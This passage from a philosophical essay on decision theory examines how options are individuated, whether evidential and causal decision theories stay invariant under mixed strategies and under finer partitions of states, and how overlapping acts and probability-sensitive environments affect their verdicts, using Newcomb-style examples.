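Another difficulty is that several different lists of options may each cover everything the agent can do. Schwarz discusses this problem in *What are our options? (again)*, for a definition from Lewis's 1981 paper on which options form a partition of the most detailed propositions that an agent can make true at will. In his example, Bob suspects, correctly, that a button is a light switch. He can press it or not, and he can also make it true that he presses it if and only if it is a light switch. Suppose he is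 90 per cent sure that the button is a switch, and he wins a prize if that last proposition is true. Pressing the button gives him a 0.9 chance of the prize, but "pressing if and only if it is a switch" appears to guarantee it.

Bob cannot choose an act under the second description unless he knows what the button does. Lewis's definition does not divide Bob's options into pressing and not pressing, because Bob can make more detailed propositions true, such as that he presses a button that is in fact a light switch. Schwarz earlier suggested restricting options to propositions the agent fully controls, but he now finds that this still allows the guaranteed prize.

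These accounts help rule out particular lists of options, but no theory of options is generally accepted. Even if one were, it would give different lists to agents with different abilities. It would settle how to describe the options of an agent with a coin, but we would still have to decide whether a decision theory's verdict about an agent without a coin was acceptable.

### Problems that respond only to actions

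We could also limit the problems a theory has to handle to those where the environment responds to the action performed, including the result of any chance device, and never to the probabilities the agent adopted. EDT then values a mixed strategy at the probability-weighted average of the values of its pure actions, as it does with a predictor of outcomes.

This excludes the two-door game with independent coins, the threshold version of Newcomb's problem, and the reinforcement learning environments that Bell and colleagues studied. It also excludes an opponent in matching pennies who has learned how often you choose heads but cannot foresee your next toss. Such opponents are one of the ordinary reasons for randomizing in games.

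Some of the problems that invariance allows are less realistic than those it excludes. Suppose a radioactive source will select your action tomorrow. A predictor who responds today to that action has to foresee the decay, while one who responds only to your probabilities needs to know only how you set the device.

The restriction does not help every theory in the table. Invariance still fails when maximin is applied to a, b and c, and when someone tosses a coin over Pascal's Wager, because nothing in either case responds to the agent. In Death in Damascus, if Death foresees the outcome of the coin toss, Harper's rule gives the same verdict with and without a coin only because it permits no option in either version.

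### Dividing states and acts more finely

A theory can be invariant when we add mixtures and still lack partition invariance, so that an act's expected utility depends on how we divide up the states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the issue with a different table for Newcomb's problem:

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
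| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Your choice affects whether the forecast is right. If the predictor has forecast one-boxing, the forecast would be right if you took one box and wrong if you took both. It is therefore a mistake to treat "forecast right" and "forecast wrong" as fixed states. Doing so, with a probability of 0.95 for "forecast right", gives each option the same value it has under EDT, so a formula meant for CDT recommends one-boxing.

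Lewis avoids the mistake by allowing only dependency hypotheses as states. He pointed out that his formula gives wrong results with other states. For instance, if each state specifies how much utility the agent ends up with, every act has the same expected utility, because the states already include the act's effects.

Jeffrey's version of EDT needs no special states. If we divide a state S into S₁ and S₂, then

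P(S | A) · V(A and S) = P(S₁ | A) · V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) · V(A and S₂)

The left side is S's contribution to the value of A, and the right side is the combined contribution of S's two parts, so the total stays the same.

Causal theorists can have partition invariance too. Jordan Howard Sobel weights the utility of each complete possible world by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act. Coarser states give the same result only if the utility for each state reflects what the act would bring about in it. James Joyce builds this requirement into his definition of the utility of an act together with a state, so his formula works with any partition. In the table above, let q be the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The forecast would be right with probability q if you took one box and 1 − q if you took both. Two-boxing is then worth 1,000 more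 than one-boxing whatever q is, as in the usual table.

A commenter in the online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* thinks this improvement may be only cosmetic. Lewis's choice of states specifies what the act cannot affect, and the invariant formulas include the same information in their probabilities of what would happen. The invariant formulas are convenient because they work with any accurate table, but they still require causal judgements.

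Partition invariance and invariance under mixing are independent: neither implies the other. Jeffrey's theory is partition invariant but does not satisfy preservation in the two-door game. Lewis's theory is linear in mixing but is not partition invariant, because it requires the right choice of states.

### Combining acts and overlapping acts

A similar contrast arises when we combine acts instead of dividing states. If A and B cannot both happen, EDT values "A or B" at an average of V(A) and V(B), weighted by how likely each is given that one of them happens, so it never ranks "A or B" above the better of the two acts. A mixture of A and B is a different option from "A or B", and EDT can rank it above both acts.

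Schwarz notes Sobel's argument that adding combined options is harmless in EDT but not in CDT. The traveller's problem suggests why. Suppose that if she took one trip or the other, she would happen to take the short trip when there was no delay and the long trip when there was one. Her causal expected utility for "take one of the trips" would then be 9.8, higher than the 8 for the short trip or the 5.8 for the long one. But she cannot choose her trip according to whether there is a delay, so "take one of the trips" should not be on her list of options.

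Options can also overlap because of how we represent them. Following Leonard Savage, decision theorists often treat an act as a function from states to outcomes. Jeffrey once suggested turning such functions into propositions of the form "if S₁, then O₁, and if S₂, then O₂". Schwarz describes a problem with this in *Overlapping acts*. Suppose another available act gives O₁ in S₁ but O₃ in S₂. If S₁ obtains and O₁ comes about, the agent has made both propositions true. If only one of the two acts maximizes expected utility, we cannot say whether she chose well.

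The overlap also distorts probabilities. In Schwarz's example, the agent assigns these probabilities to the four possibilities:

| | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | O₁ (0.1) | O₂ (0.4) |
| Act 2 | O₁ (0.4) | O₃ (0.1) |

Given act 1, the probability of O₂ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But the proposition for act 1 is also true if the agent performs act 2 in state S₁, so the probability of O₂ given that proposition is only 0.4/0.9 = 4/9.

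Mixtures can overlap with pure actions in the same way. "Go left on heads and right on tails" agrees with "go left on both" whenever the coin lands heads. If we described the options only by these conditionals, someone who followed the coin and went left would have performed both, although EDT values them very differently in the two-door game. To test the three conditions, we have to specify in each option whether the agent used the coin.

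### When the environment responds to probabilities

A theory's verdicts should not be invariant when the environment responds to the agent's probabilities and that response is an ordinary effect of tossing a coin. Suppose a friend will pay you 10 to let a coin choose between two drinks, each worth 40 to you. Tossing the coin is worth 50, so preservation fails under both CDT and EDT. This is not an objection to either theory, because you get the extra 10 only if you toss the coin. The table's entry for CDT assumes that there are no such effects.

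In the two-door game, your toss does not affect how the copy responds. A defender of EDT can argue that this makes no difference, because people who toss still do better on average than those who don't. If we require preservation, we must either keep the verdict to stay out when a coin is available or reject it even for agents without one.

A causal theorist can answer that the toss appears better only because EDT evaluates each option under a different assumption about the copy. If the copy goes left with probability l and right with probability r, then going left is worth 100r, going right is worth 100l, and tossing a fair coin is worth 50(l + r), which is never more than the better door. Gibbard's objection to comparing strategies against different responses from an opponent supports this answer. But a supporter of EDT will reject holding the copy's probabilities fixed, just as she rejects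 holding the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem. Invariance therefore gives her no new reason to change her mind.

Letting probabilities affect the verdict also faces a practical objection, because it may be unclear which probabilities the environment responds to. An undecided person, a person who deliberately tosses a coin and Schwarz's robot on a slippery floor might each go left with probability 0.8. A predictor could treat all three alike or respond only to the deliberate toss. EDT can handle either case once the problem specifies how the predictor responds, but a list of the available actions and their probabilities does not include this.
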